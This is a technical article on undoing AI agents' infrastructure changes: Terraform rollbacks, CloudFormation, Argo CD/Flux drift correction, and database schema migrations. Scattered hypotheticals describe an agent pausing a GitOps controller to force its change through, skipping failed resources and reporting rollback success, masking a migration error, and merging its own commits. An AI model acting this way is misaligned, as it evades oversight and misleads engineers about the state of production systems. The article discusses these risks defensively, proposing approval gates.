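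A user in the forum thread *How to restore (Azure )* created a resource group, a container for related resources, on Microsoft's cloud and then rolled the Terraform state back to the previous version. The group still existed, but Terraform planned to create it again. Someone replied that restoring a state backup after a later apply leaves the state "totally out of sync with reality".

An old state file would have no effect on the shop's connection limit. On the next run, Terraform would look up the limit, find 300 and update the file. The code also specifies 300, so the plan would contain no changes.

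Restoring the state file can do more harm if the agent has created something. Suppose it added a read replica, a second database that copies the first and answers some of its queries. If an engineer restores the old code but keeps the current state file, Terraform plans to delete the replica because it is in the state file but not in the code. If the engineer restores both, Terraform has no record of the replica, which keeps running and costing money. An agent asked to "put everything back to last week" could easily restore both.

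Old state files have legitimate uses. HashiCorp suggests restoring one when the current file is corrupted, and the reply in the Azure thread mentions failed upgrades of Terraform itself in which no resources changed. Without a rollback button, someone has to upload the old file with `terraform state push`. An answer in *Removing last record terraform state in a terraform workspace* warns that this may require the risky `-force` option.

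### Returning to an earlier commit

HashiCorp's recommended method uses Git, the version-control system in which most teams keep their code. Each saved change there is a commit.

1. Find the last commit that worked.
2. Run `git revert` on the faulty commit, which adds a new commit with the opposite edits.
3. Run `terraform plan` and check that it lists only the intended changes.
4. Run `terraform apply`.

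An agent might instead copy the whole folder from last week's commit, which would also undo everyone else's later changes. In the earlier example, a colleague raised the connection limit from the agent's 300 to 350. Restoring last week's files would set it back to 100 without warning. `git revert` would stop and report a conflict because the colleague edited the same line, and someone would have to choose the limit.

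Some changes have no commit to revert. Teams often set variables outside the repository, and `terraform apply -replace` rebuilds a faulty resource without a code change. An engineer reversing an agent's work therefore needs a list of the commands it ran as well as its commits.

In Terraform Enterprise, which companies host themselves, pushing a revert to a connected repository automatically starts a run. An agent with permission to push to that repository can start changes to production, so the company should require an engineer's approval between the plan and the apply.

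### A setting that Terraform can change in place

The connection limit is the easy case. After the revert, a shortened plan looks like this:

```
~ resource "aws_db_parameter_group" "orders" {
    ~ value = "300" -> "100"
  }
Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The `~` means Terraform will change the existing resource and keep its data. PostgreSQL reads this limit only when it starts, so the database will keep accepting up to 300 connections until someone restarts it, even after Terraform reports success.

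Some changes made in place can't be reversed in place. AWS's *Monitor the progress of a stack update* includes the log of a failed attempt to reduce a database's storage from 10 to 5 gigabytes. AWS rejected the change because the size "cannot be less than current size". If the shop's agent doubled the database's storage from 100 to 200 gigabytes, the plan to reverse it could look as harmless as the plan above and then fail during the apply. The shop would have to keep the larger disk and change the code back to 200, or move its data to a new, smaller database.

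### A database that Terraform has to replace

Suppose the shop's database is unencrypted, and the agent adds one line to the code, `storage_encrypted = true`. AWS allows this setting only when it creates a database, as AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* explains. Terraform therefore plans a replacement, which means destroying the resource and creating a new one in its place:

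```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A user who added the same line saw this result in the plan before applying anything, and described it in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*.

If the agent applies the plan, Terraform deletes the old database and then creates an empty, encrypted one with the same name. Reverting the commit changes `true` back to `false`, which AWS doesn't allow on an existing database either, so Terraform would replace the database with another empty one. If the application had recreated its tables at startup and taken 7,200 orders over an hour, the revert would delete those orders too.

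According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, the `create_before_destroy` setting makes Terraform create the new resource before deleting the old one. This shortens the interruption for a web server, but it doesn't preserve the shop's orders, because Terraform doesn't copy them to the new database. The new database would also need a different name, since both would exist for a time.

To encrypt the data safely, AWS recommends taking a snapshot of the database, making an encrypted copy of the snapshot and restoring a new database from that copy. The shop would have to stop taking orders in the meantime, or use AWS's migration service to keep the new database up to date until the switch. After an accidental replacement, the team has to restore the data from a snapshot, if one survives, because reverting the code doesn't bring the data back.

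### An apply that fails partway

When Terraform hits an error during an apply, it reports the error, updates the state file with the changes it has already made, unlocks the file and exits. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* confirms that Terraform doesn't reverse those changes, and demonstrates a recovery. An engineer saves a plan to add a file to an S3 bucket, then deletes the bucket by hand before applying the plan. The apply fails because the saved plan depends on the bucket. Applying a new plan creates both the bucket and the file. But the new bucket has a different, automatically generated name, so any program that had stored the old name would still fail.

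Suppose the shop agent's commit raises the connection limit and adds the read replica and a cache server. AWS makes the first two changes but rejects the cache server because the shop's account has reached its quota. If the team gets a higher quota and applies the code again, Terraform creates only the cache server. If the team instead reverts the commit and applies the older code, Terraform deletes the replica and lowers the limit. Either option is reasonable, because the replica holds only copies of data in the main database.

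A replacement that fails partway is much more serious. Terraform might delete the old database and then fail to create the new one because the chosen machine type doesn't support encryption. The shop would have no database, and reverting the code would create an empty one.

In Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway*, an engineer saved Terraform's full output to a file outside Git and recorded the exit code while diagnosing a failed apply. An agent should do the same before it tries a repair, since later attempts may produce different errors.

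### An argument about automatic rollback

In the HashiCorp forum thread *Apply previous state file or undo plan*, the user thenom asked how to reverse failed applies automatically. The user planned to save the state file before each run and, if the run failed, make AWS match the saved file.

A Terraform developer with the username apparentlymart replied that rollback "isn't a well-defined operation" for the objects Terraform manages. Once Terraform has destroyed an object, it can only create a similar one. A state file is also too incomplete to serve as configuration. The developer recommended against any automatic action after an error, because Terraform's designers intended a person to review each proposal and respond to failures.

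thenom objected that many changes to networks and security settings destroy nothing. Reversing them automatically would shorten outages, and a test could confirm that the service worked again. Even after losing a disk, an engineer would find it easier to make repairs if everything else was back to normal than if the system was stuck halfway.

The developer then outlined a "best effort" procedure:

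1. Apply the new code. If this succeeds, save the commit's ID as the last success and stop.
2. If it fails, look up the last successful commit. If there is none, stop with an error.
3. Switch to that commit and save a plan. If planning fails, stop with an error.
4. Convert the plan to JSON, and have a program written by the team decide whether it is safe. If it isn't, stop with an error.
5. Apply the saved plan once, and stop whether or not it succeeds.

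Terraform doesn't track commits, so the team has to record the last one applied successfully. The developer suggested having Terraform save the commit's ID in the state file after every other step has succeeded as a workaround, but thought a separate system would be easier.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. The JSON plan lists the actions for each resource, and a replacement appears as a "delete" and a "create". The shop's program could reject any plan that deletes a resource holding original data. It would then allow restoring the old connection limit and removing the replica, but block the second database replacement. The program also needs a list of settings that it may change in place, because reverting a firewall rule could reopen a security hole without deleting anything.

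thenom seems right about changes in place, where waiting for a person only prolongs the outage. The argument about the halfway state is weaker if a database is missing. A shop without a database is plainly broken, so someone will look for a backup. If an automatic rollback creates an empty database and the shop starts taking orders again, the team may notice later and will then have to merge the new orders with the restored ones. The rule for the shop should therefore also refuse to create an empty database in place of one that has disappeared.

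A revert can also remove settings that Terraform needs to delete a resource. Terraform connects to each outside service through a plug-in called a provider. Suppose the faulty commit added a monitoring service's provider and an alert that uses it. Reverting the commit removes both from the code, so Terraform has to delete the alert but no longer has the settings for connecting to the service. The team can avoid this by removing the alert in one commit, applying it, and removing the provider in the next. An automatic return to the last successful commit skips that first step, so the developer warned users to expect some rollbacks to fail.

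### Tools that roll back automatically

Harness sells a version of this procedure, described in *Rollback Infrastructure with the Terraform Rollback step*. When a deployment fails, the step returns to the configuration and state of the latest successful deployment with the same identifier. It doesn't cover resources that earlier deployments under that identifier created but that are missing from the latest successful state. The step's name is also easy to confuse with that of Harness's state rollback, which changes no resources. An agent that chose state rollback by mistake could report a successful rollback while the faulty change was still live.

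For Oracle's cloud, *Creating an Apply Rollback Job* recommends that a person choose an earlier successful run, generate a rollback plan from it and check the plan before applying it.

CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, manages resources in groups called stacks. When a stack update fails, CloudFormation by default returns the resources it has already updated to their earlier configurations. It can do this even after it has started replacing a resource, because it usually works in the opposite order to Terraform. According to AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources*, it creates the new resource, points other resources to it and then deletes the old one. If another part of the update fails, a database being replaced normally still exists with its data.

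That protection ends once the update succeeds. For example, changing a database's port in CloudFormation replaces the database, and CloudFormation then deletes the old one. AWS advises taking a snapshot first and loading the data from it into the replacement. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes an option that keeps the old database or takes a snapshot before deleting it. But CloudFormation stops managing a database kept this way. If the shop later reverted the port, CloudFormation would create a third database rather than return to the first.

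The rollback can also fail. AWS's *Continue rolling back an update* gives the example of an old database that someone has deleted outside CloudFormation. CloudFormation still has the database in its records, so it tries to return to it and fails. The stack then enters the `UPDATE_ROLLBACK_FAILED` state, in which it cannot be updated. In most cases, someone must fix the cause before continuing the rollback.

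CloudFormation can also skip resources it can't roll back. It then marks them as complete, although they no longer match the stack's template, the file that describes what should exist. AWS's *continue-update-rollback* warns that unless someone corrects the mismatch before the next update, that update may fail and the stack can become unrecoverable. An agent trying to clear the error might skip the database and report that the rollback succeeded. The shop should let only engineers use this option.

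A team can also turn off automatic rollback and keep the resources that succeeded. AWS's *Choose how to handle failures when provisioning resources* describes three ways to continue: retry the failed resources, change the template and update again, or roll back. Retrying suits a failure caused by a missing permission, since the template was correct. The `rollback-stack` command deletes a stack that has never reached a stable state, so an agent that uses it after a failed first deployment will also remove the resources that worked.

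A failed update is safer in CloudFormation than in Terraform because CloudFormation rolls back automatically. This rollback offers less protection when an update completes without errors but makes the wrong change.

### Agents, plans and the LocalStack demonstration

Agents can read plans, but they don't always recognise a warning in one, as the duplicate resources at DataTalks.Club showed.

A more favourable example comes from LocalStack, which sells an AWS emulator that runs on a developer's own computer. *Give Your AI Agent an Undo Button for AWS State* (Mishra, 2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Code controlled the emulator. The agent deployed a sample application that saves customers' requests in a database table, and took a snapshot of the whole emulator. The LocalStack team then made a one-line change that looked harmless. The next deployment succeeded, but all the records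 were gone. The agent noticed the loss and restored the data from the snapshot. The team then corrected the line and redeployed the application.

This is a vendor's tutorial about its own product, with a single prepared fault, so it doesn't show how often agents notice missing data. The agent also found the loss after the deployment, when a real shop would already have been failing.

The recovery was also unusually easy, because loading a LocalStack snapshot replaces everything in the emulator and removes any resource created since the snapshot. AWS has no equivalent for a whole production system. For the type of table in the tutorial, AWS can restore the data to any second in the past 35 days, but it writes the data to a new table, which can take hours. The team then has to point the application to that table and deal with any orders that arrived after the restore point.

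The emulator is more useful for rehearsing a change before it reaches production. *Rise of the local cloud* (Branscombe, 2026) reports that such emulators have become an important part of coding with agents. The shop's agent could load 500 test orders into an emulated database, add the encryption line, apply the code and count the orders again. A count of zero would show within minutes that the change had removed the orders, which a rehearsal with an empty database would miss. An emulator may not copy all of AWS's rules, so the team would still need to check the production plan.

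Agents may also help engineers understand a confusing plan. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user made a small change elsewhere in the code and got a plan to destroy and recreate the database. The plan didn't clearly identify the cause. The user suspected encryption, because the code turned it on but the database came from an unencrypted snapshot. An agent could test that explanation by comparing the code, the state file and the live settings. The program that checks for deletions should still block the plan while the agent investigates, so that the shop doesn't lose its orders if the explanation is wrong.

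## Drift detection and automatic reversal of changes made outside the code

With some tools, an older configuration takes effect only when someone applies it. Others compare the live system with the code every few minutes and undo any differences in the live system, whether they came from an agent's mistake or an engineer's emergency repair.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a difference between desired and actual state caused by a change made outside the code. If the shop's agent raised the database's connection limit from 100 to 300 with a direct call to AWS, that is drift, because the Terraform files still specify 100. There are three cases:

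- Someone alters a managed resource, as the agent did with the connection limit.
- Someone deletes a managed resource, such as the database's read replica.
- Someone creates a resource that isn't in the code, such as a second replica.

Terraform detects the altered limit and the missing replica. Its next plan would lower the limit to 100 and create a new replica, so applying it can reverse the agent's call even though there is no commit to revert. But a colleague may run that plan a week later while changing something else, and approve the lower limit without knowing why the agent raised it. Terraform doesn't detect the extra replica, because it checks only the resources in its state file.

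HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* shows how one manual change can mix these cases. An engineer creates a set of firewall rules that opens port 8080 and attaches it to a virtual machine, replacing the set that let engineers log in. Running `terraform plan -refresh-only`, which lists drift without proposing to reverse it, shows that the machine has a different set of rules but gives only the set's ID, not the rules themselves. An ordinary apply would detach the new set. To keep it, the engineer adds it to the code, imports it and applies the code. This also restores the login access, which would have stayed lost if the engineer had accepted the drift as it stood.

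HCP Terraform can check for drift on a schedule, for example every 24 hours. HashiCorp's *Health* says these checks report drift and propose a correction but change nothing. They cover only differences that contradict the code, so if the shop's files didn't set a connection limit, the agent's limit of 300 wouldn't appear. HCP Terraform pauses the checks after a failed run, and a new run cancels any check in progress. An agent that runs Terraform all day, or leaves a failed run behind, can therefore stop the checks that would have revealed its other changes.

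Terraform 1.17, released in October 2026, has a `-minimal-refresh` option that could also hide drift. With this option, Terraform looks up only resources with proposed changes, according to the HashiCorp release notes in Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An agent might choose it for speed. Since the code and the state file both give the limit as 100, Terraform would presumably propose no change, skip the lookup and miss the change to 300.

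Finding resources that were never in the code takes a separate search. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* describes queries that list unmanaged resources and generate the code for importing them. A query might list every running virtual machine in one region with a certain tag. The feature arrived in Terraform 1.14 and, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import*, covered only some AWS resource types at the time. To write a query, the team also has to guess what type of resource the agent created.

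### How Argo CD and Flux correct drift

GitOps means keeping a system's desired state in a Git repository and letting a controller reconcile the system to it. Argo CD and Flux are open-source controllers that do this for Kubernetes. Both work in a loop:

1. The controller fetches the latest commit and works out which objects it describes.
2. It compares them with the live objects. Flux uses a dry run, in which the cluster calculates what would change without changing it.
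3. It reports the result. Argo CD marks an application as "OutOfSync" if its live objects differ from Git.
4. It applies Git's description to the objects that differ. Argo CD calls this self-healing when the change happened in the cluster and not in Git.
5. It deletes, or prunes, objects that it created from an earlier commit but that the latest one no longer contains.

Their defaults differ a great deal, as Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* and Flux's *Kustomization* show.

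| | Argo CD | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for new commits | Every 2 to 3 minutes | At an interval the team sets (5 minutes in Flux's example) |
| Deploying them automatically | Off by default | On |
| Reversing changes made in the cluster | Off by default; once on, after 5 seconds | On, at an interval of at least 60 seconds (10 minutes in Flux's example) |
| Pruning | Off by default | The team must choose |

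If a team turns on automated sync in Argo CD but not self-healing, the controller deploys each commit once and then leaves manual changes in place until the next commit. A colleague who merges a spelling fix a week later can erase an engineer's manual repair without knowing it exists.

### An agent edits the live cluster

Suppose the agent deploys version 2 by changing the image in the live Deployment, while Git still specifies version 1. If Argo CD's self-healing is on, the controller restores version 1's image after five seconds. Version 2's Pods take 30 seconds to become ready, so no customer reaches version 2's faulty checkout.

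If Flux checks every ten minutes, the result depends on when the agent made the edit. The outcome is the same if the edit came just before a check. If it came just after one, version 2 serves customers for most of the ten minutes and overcharges up to about 120 of them. Flux then restores version 1, possibly removing the evidence before an engineer works out what went wrong.

The delay can also mislead the agent. It might check the shop after two minutes, see version 2 running and report success, eight minutes before the controller reverses the change. An agent that notices the reversal may repeat its edit or, worse, find the setting that pauses the controller and use it to finish the task. The shop should not let the agent change the controller's settings, for the same reason that it withholds `--force-conflicts` in Helm.

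Neither controller removes everything an agent adds to a cluster. Flux prunes only objects that it applied, so the scheduled job the agent created with kubectl to retry failed payments would remain after every check.

### An agent merges the same edit into Git

Now suppose the agent commits the new image to the repository and merges the commit. Argo CD deploys version 2 and reverts changes made to it outside the repository. An engineer who sees the complaints and runs `kubectl rollout undo` gets a message that the Deployment has rolled back. Five seconds later, before any version 1 Pod is ready, Argo CD restores version 2, and the shop continues to overcharge 12 customers a minute.

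Argo CD has its own rollback command, but it doesn't work while automated sync is on. Without this restriction, the controller would deploy version 2 again after the rollback, because Git would still specify it.

The engineer can either revert the commit in Git or pause the controller and then roll back. After a revert, Argo CD may take up to three minutes to detect the change, and another 36 customers would be overcharged before the rollout begins, so the engineer should start a sync by hand. Pausing is faster if the repository requires a slow review. However, suspending Flux stops new commits from reaching the cluster as well as stopping drift correction, so a colleague's urgent fix could sit in Git while everyone assumes it is live. In Argo CD, turning off automated sync on an individual application has no effect if the application was generated from a shared template, called an ApplicationSet.

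GitOps still has a large advantage for a team that uses agents. The agent needs permission only to propose commits, so the team can take away its access to the cluster. Every change then has an author, a diff and a commit to revert. But all of the protection now depends on controlling what gets merged, because the controller checks only that the cluster matches Git, not that the configuration in Git is correct. An agent that can approve and merge its own commits has as much power over production as it had with kubectl, and the controller will reapply the agent's mistakes if someone fixes them directly in the cluster.

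Pruning adds to the risk, because if an agent reorganises the repository and accidentally leaves out a file, a controller with pruning on deletes the objects in that file. By default, Argo CD does not prune all of an application's objects, so it would block a commit that emptied the folder but not one that removed 19 of the shop's 20 objects. Flux stores its instructions for each application in an object called a Kustomization. If pruning is on, deleting that object also deletes everything Flux applied from it, unless its deletion policy is set to `Orphan`, which leaves the application running.

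### A volume that comes back empty

Self-healing can restore a deleted object only from its description. Suppose the shop keeps customers' photos of returned goods on a persistent volume, and Git contains the volume claim. To repair a Pod that won't start, the agent deletes the Pod and the claim. With common storage settings, Kubernetes then deletes the volume and the photos. The controller recreates the missing claim with the right name and size. Kubernetes supplies an empty volume, the Pod starts, and Argo CD reports that the application matches Git.

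That report is correct, since Git never contained any photos. But the loss is easy to miss while everything seems to work, as it is with an empty replacement database. The last backup that contains the photos may expire before a customer asks about a return.

The settings that protect volumes from these controllers don't prevent the agent from deleting a volume claim directly. Argo CD's *Sync Options* describes an annotation, `Delete=false`, that keeps a claim when someone deletes the application, and Flux has a label that exempts an object from pruning.

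Flux can itself cause data loss. Some fields, such as a volume claim's storage type, can't change after creation, so an attempt to correct them fails. If the team has turned on Flux's `force` option, Flux replaces the object instead. Flux's documentation warns of downtime and advises using the option only temporarily, but for a volume claim the greater danger is that the replacement starts empty.

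A team could reasonably let a controller correct the shop's containers without approval, because the containers hold no data. If a volume or database is missing, the controller should send an alert and wait. The simplest way to arrange this is to keep volumes and databases out of the self-healing application and manage them where a person approves each change.

### When the change outside the code was right

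Automatic reversal assumes that the code is right whenever it differs from the live system. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found that engineers often have good reasons to bypass the code. During an incident, changing the system directly is faster than committing code. When tuning performance, engineers may want to try ten values in an afternoon without writing and deploying code for each. While debugging, they turn on extra logging for an hour. Drift begins when nobody copies the useful changes back into the code.

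If someone scales a shop from 20 Pods to 40 for a sale but Git still specifies 20, Argo CD's self-healing cuts it back to 20 five seconds later. Self-healing could also undo an engineer's manual repair during an outage, and the engineer would have to find out why the repair keeps disappearing before fixing anything else.

The controller can also undo the work of other programs. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) recounts an incident on a small cluster where Git specified far more Pods than the load required. At every check, Flux raised the number of Pods to match Git, and the cluster ran out of room and added a machine. An autoscaler, which adjusts the number to match the load, then lowered it, and the cluster removed the machine. Both programs were working as configured, but the cycle repeated at every check until it became what the post calls a "SEV2 incident".

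Flux lets a team list fields to ignore, so the team can exempt the number of Pods from correction while Flux still enforces the image, the memory limits and everything else. Flux still sets the number when it first creates the Deployment, so a new application can start with ten Pods instead of one. After that, if the cluster's records show that another program owns the field through server-side apply, Flux leaves the field out of its updates and gives up its own ownership. If Flux is the only owner through server-side apply, it copies the live value into its update, which preserves even a change somebody made with kubectl.

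Agents can therefore also change an ignored field without Flux reverting it. If Flux ignores the replica count and the shop's agent scales the checkout to zero, Flux won't scale it back up. A rule that doesn't name its target applies to every object in the Kustomization, and later changes to an ignored field in Git may have no effect. The shop should limit each rule to individual fields on named objects and deny the agent permission to write the rules.

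### Seeing what a correction would overwrite

In November 2025, AWS introduced a more cautious approach in CloudFormation, the drift-aware change set (AWS, 2025). A change set lists proposed changes, similar to a Terraform plan. A standard change set compares the new template with the last one and ignores any changes made outside CloudFormation in between. A drift-aware change set also reads the live settings.

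AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives the example of a function that runs with 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 MB in AWS's web console. Later, a developer who doesn't know about the repair sets 256 MB in the template. The standard comparison is between 128 and 256, so the change looks like an increase, but it would halve the memory and might bring the outage back. The drift-aware change set shows all three numbers, and the developer changes the template to 512.

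The same tool can find changes that should be reversed. In another of AWS's examples, a developer opens a port for remote login while debugging and forgets to close it. The template hasn't changed, so a standard change set is empty, but a drift-aware one includes removing the rule that opened the port. In a third example, it recreates a deleted storage bucket for logs. As with the shop's photos, the template can restore the bucket's settings but not the old logs.

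If a drift-aware deployment fails, CloudFormation returns resources to their actual state before the deployment, so it would keep the engineer's 512 MB. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* lists some gaps. CloudFormation can't correct drift in settings that are fixed at creation, doesn't compare the live values of passwords, and falls back to the older comparison for some types of resource. It can also treat a change made by another team's code as drift. If the security team's stack attaches an access policy to a role in the shop's stack, a change set for the shop may propose to detach the policy.

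The change set has no effect until someone executes it, so a reviewer can first ask about the 512 MB. As with a saved Terraform plan, the agent can prepare the change set, but an engineer should approve and execute it.

### Changing the code to match the system

NSync, a system by Yang and colleagues, keeps the change instead of reversing it and has an AI agent update the Terraform code to include it. It starts from the provider's audit log, which records API calls whether they came from Terraform, the web console or a script. The log therefore includes newly created resources that Terraform can't detect.

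In the largest project tested, an average scenario produced 3,736 log events, of which only about eight changed anything. NSync therefore discards read-only calls and repeated attempts. A language model then labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach. Simple rules reduce these calls to their lasting effects. For example, attaching a disk and later removing it cancel out. The rules group calls by resource and don't rely on their order, because log entries can arrive out of sequence.

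An agent then edits the code and checks its work with read-only tools, because testing an edit by applying it could damage production. One tool lists the differences that remain and where they belong in the code. Another makes the agent review all its edits so far. The agent also keeps notes on what worked for each project.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They compared it with a baseline agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

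| Share of scenarios solved | NSync | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three attempts correct | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Single attempt | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The single-attempt figures are more relevant to a working team, because a team wouldn't have the right answer that the researchers used to pick out the correct attempt. At 0.80, one update in five needs correction. Newer models would probably do better with either set of tools.

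Terraform's plan treats the code as correct and lists the changes that would reverse the drift. The baseline agent read long plans and sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing code, which would have undone the changes it was supposed to preserve. NSync was given a report that doesn't frame drift as an error. Without that report, its success rate on one project fell from 0.98 to 0.60, even with three attempts.

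The researchers created each scenario by writing an altered Terraform configuration and applying it from a separate folder. This gave them an exact answer to check against, but it also made the test easier by guaranteeing that Terraform code could express every change. Engineers working in a web console during an outage may make changes that are harder to express in code.

A more serious limit is that NSync treats every change as one to keep. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of which changes to reverse for future work. If the shop's agent opened the database to the internet while debugging, NSync would write the open port into the code, and every later apply would enforce it. NSync also treats account details and timestamps as noise, although a reviewer would want them. A change the on-call engineer made during an outage should probably stay, but one made by an agent told to work only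 on the checkout probably shouldn't. A team using a tool like NSync should have it propose a commit, attach the name and time from the log, and let a person decide whether to keep the change.

### When the tools that report drift are wrong

An agent looking for drift relies on tools that can return a wrong answer without an error. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) gives the example of a command that tests whether a server is reachable by contacting its usual network address. If the network has since given that address to another machine, the test succeeds whether or not the server is reachable.

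In RIVA, one agent reads the specification and chooses a property to check, and a second agent writes and runs the commands. They share a record of every check, and the first agent may reach a conclusion about a property only after two different tools have tested it. For example, the agents might read a container's logs through Kubernetes and then read the log files directly on the machine.

The researchers compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents detect, locate or explain faults in a test system. In some runs, the researchers made the log-reading tool or the metrics-reading tool return empty text. Both RIVA and the single agent used the open-weight model gpt-oss:120b and attempted each task five times.

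| Tasks solved (percent) | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| RIVA, one check required | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| RIVA, two checks required | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, three checks required | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the two kinds of broken tool, RIVA raised the success rate from 27.3 to 50.0 percent. The single agent did almost as well with a broken tool as without one, so there was little to recover from, although Abuzakuk and colleagues present the gain as recovery from faulty tools. With working tools, the second check appears to help more than the division of labour, to which they attribute most of the gain. When RIVA requires only one check, it still has two agents but does no better than the single agent. Requiring a third check reduced the score to zero because the benchmark rarely offered three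 different ways to test the same thing, and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

A system that is wrong half the time shouldn't trigger automatic reversals. The benchmark also tests fault diagnosis rather than comparing a live system with its Terraform files, and the researchers call for a more suitable benchmark. For anything with a recorded value, such as the connection limit, an ordinary comparison is exact and takes less computation. A second check is more useful where an empty result could mean two things. If the shop's agent searches the logs for failed orders and finds none, it should also count the new rows in the `orders` table, since a broken log search and a healthy checkout both return nothing.

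## Database schema migrations and the choice between rolling back and fixing forward

Argo CD, Helm and Terraform do not undo the shop's column rename, so reversing it means changing the database directly. The rename is a schema migration, a change to a database's structure, such as its tables and columns. Teams usually write each migration as a file of SQL, the language for querying and changing databases. A migration tool runs the files in order and records which ones it has run.

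### Down migrations

Many migration tools let a developer write two scripts for each change, an "up" script that makes it and a "down" script that reverses it. The down script for the rename is an exact inverse. But suppose the agent drops a column of gift messages that it believes nobody uses:

```
-- up
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN gift_message;
-- down
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN gift_message text;
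```

Running both scripts restores the column but not its messages, so the team needs a backup to recover them. Dropping a column also removes the indexes and table constraints that involve it, according to PostgreSQL's manual, and this down script recreates none of them. If the down script marks the column `NOT NULL`, which requires a value in every row, PostgreSQL rejects the change because the existing orders have no value for it. An agent could get past the error by adding an empty default value, and the migration tool would then report that the database was back at its earlier version.

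Reversing an addition can lose data too. If version 2 added the gift message column and customers have been writing messages for an hour, the down script deletes an hour of messages. Version 1 would have ignored the extra column. An agent asked to roll back a release should therefore restore the code and leave added columns where they are.

### The rename as a single command

The agent renamed the column like this:

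```
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN address TO shipping_address;
```

The rename command takes milliseconds, and so does its reverse, but neither can happen at the same moment as the code change, as Barnett explains in *Backward compatible database changes* for the database company PlanetScale. Kubernetes replaces the shop's 20 Pods in two rounds of 30 seconds, and in the second round both versions serve customers. Whenever the agent runs the rename during that minute, some Pods are using the wrong name, and between 20 and 80 orders fail, depending on the timing. Rolling back takes another minute, during which orders fail in the same way.

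A blue-green switch shortens the overlap between the old and new versions, but according to freeCodeCamp's guide to such deployments, the instant return to blue becomes "hollow" once the database has changed in a way blue can't handle. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) describes mismatches of this kind as a recurring cause of failure across millions of production data jobs, and as likely to be more severe when agents work on the data.

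### The rename in six stages

Expand and contract is a way to change a schema by adding the new form, moving readers and writers over, and removing the old form last. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) divides it into six phases. To follow them, the shop needs two versions of the application between version 1 and version 2:

- Version 1 reads and writes `address`.
- Version 1.1 reads `address` and writes both columns.
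- Version 1.2 reads `shipping_address` and writes both columns.
- Version 2 reads and writes `shipping_address`.

**Stage 1: add the new column.** It has to allow empty values, because version 1 won't fill it.

```
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN shipping_address text;
```

**Stage 2: write to both.** The team deploys version 1.1, which saves each address twice.

```
INSERT INTO orders (customer_id, address, shipping_address)
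VALUES (812, '12 High Street', '12 High Street');
```

**Stage 3 copies the old rows.** A program repeats this command until the command changes no more rows. On a large table, the program should also work through the order numbers in ranges so that each batch doesn't search the whole table again.

```
UPDATE orders SET shipping_address = address
WHERE id IN (
  SELECT id FROM orders
  WHERE shipping_address IS DISTINCT FROM address
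  LIMIT 1000);
```

**Stage 4: read from the new column.** The team deploys version 1.2.

**Stage 5: stop writing the old column.** The team runs a command to remove the requirement that every order have a value in `address`, then deploys version 2. Without that command, which a reader of Microsoft's post pointed out, every new order would fail.

```
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN address DROP NOT NULL;
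```

**Stage 6: drop the old column.**

```
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN address;
```

The copying in stage 3 should start only once every Pod runs version 1.1. Otherwise a remaining version 1 Pod could update a customer's address after the program has copied it, and the new column would keep the old address. Prisma, which makes a widely used database library, notes that some teams copy first and add the double writing later. They then need a second pass that compares the columns, as the command above does. Microsoft's example looks only for empty values, so it would miss changed addresses. Its loop would also run forever if any user had no name, because that row would stay empty after every pass.

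Double writing is also easy to get wrong. Microsoft's sample code builds the value for the old `Name` column before it assigns the new first and last names, so as printed it would save the user's previous name in that column. An agent that copies the pattern could make the same mistake without causing an error. Before stage 4, the shop should count the orders whose two addresses differ and continue only if the count is zero.

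### Which application versions work at each stage

| Database after | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change yet | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1. Column added | Works | Works | Old orders lack addresses | Fails |
| 2. Writing to both | Works | Works | Old orders lack addresses | Fails |
| 3. Old rows copied | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| **4. Reading the new column (last stage from which returning to version 1 loses nothing)** | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
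| 5. Old column no longer written | New orders lack addresses | New orders lack addresses | Works | Works |
| 6. Old column dropped | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Prisma's claim that a team can roll back without data loss at "most points" is more accurate than Barnett's claim that it can do so at any step. Once the application stops writing to the old column at stage 5, that column becomes "stale by design", in Microsoft's words. If the shop redeployed version 1 an hour later, the warehouse would have 7,200 orders with no address. To avoid this, the team could return to version 1.2 or copy the addresses back before restoring version 1.

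A rename is easy to reverse because both columns hold the same text. Even after stage 6, the team could recreate `address` and fill it from `shipping_address`. Returning to version 1 at stage 3 or 4 creates a little extra work, because version 1 leaves the new column empty and the team has to run the copying again before the next attempt.

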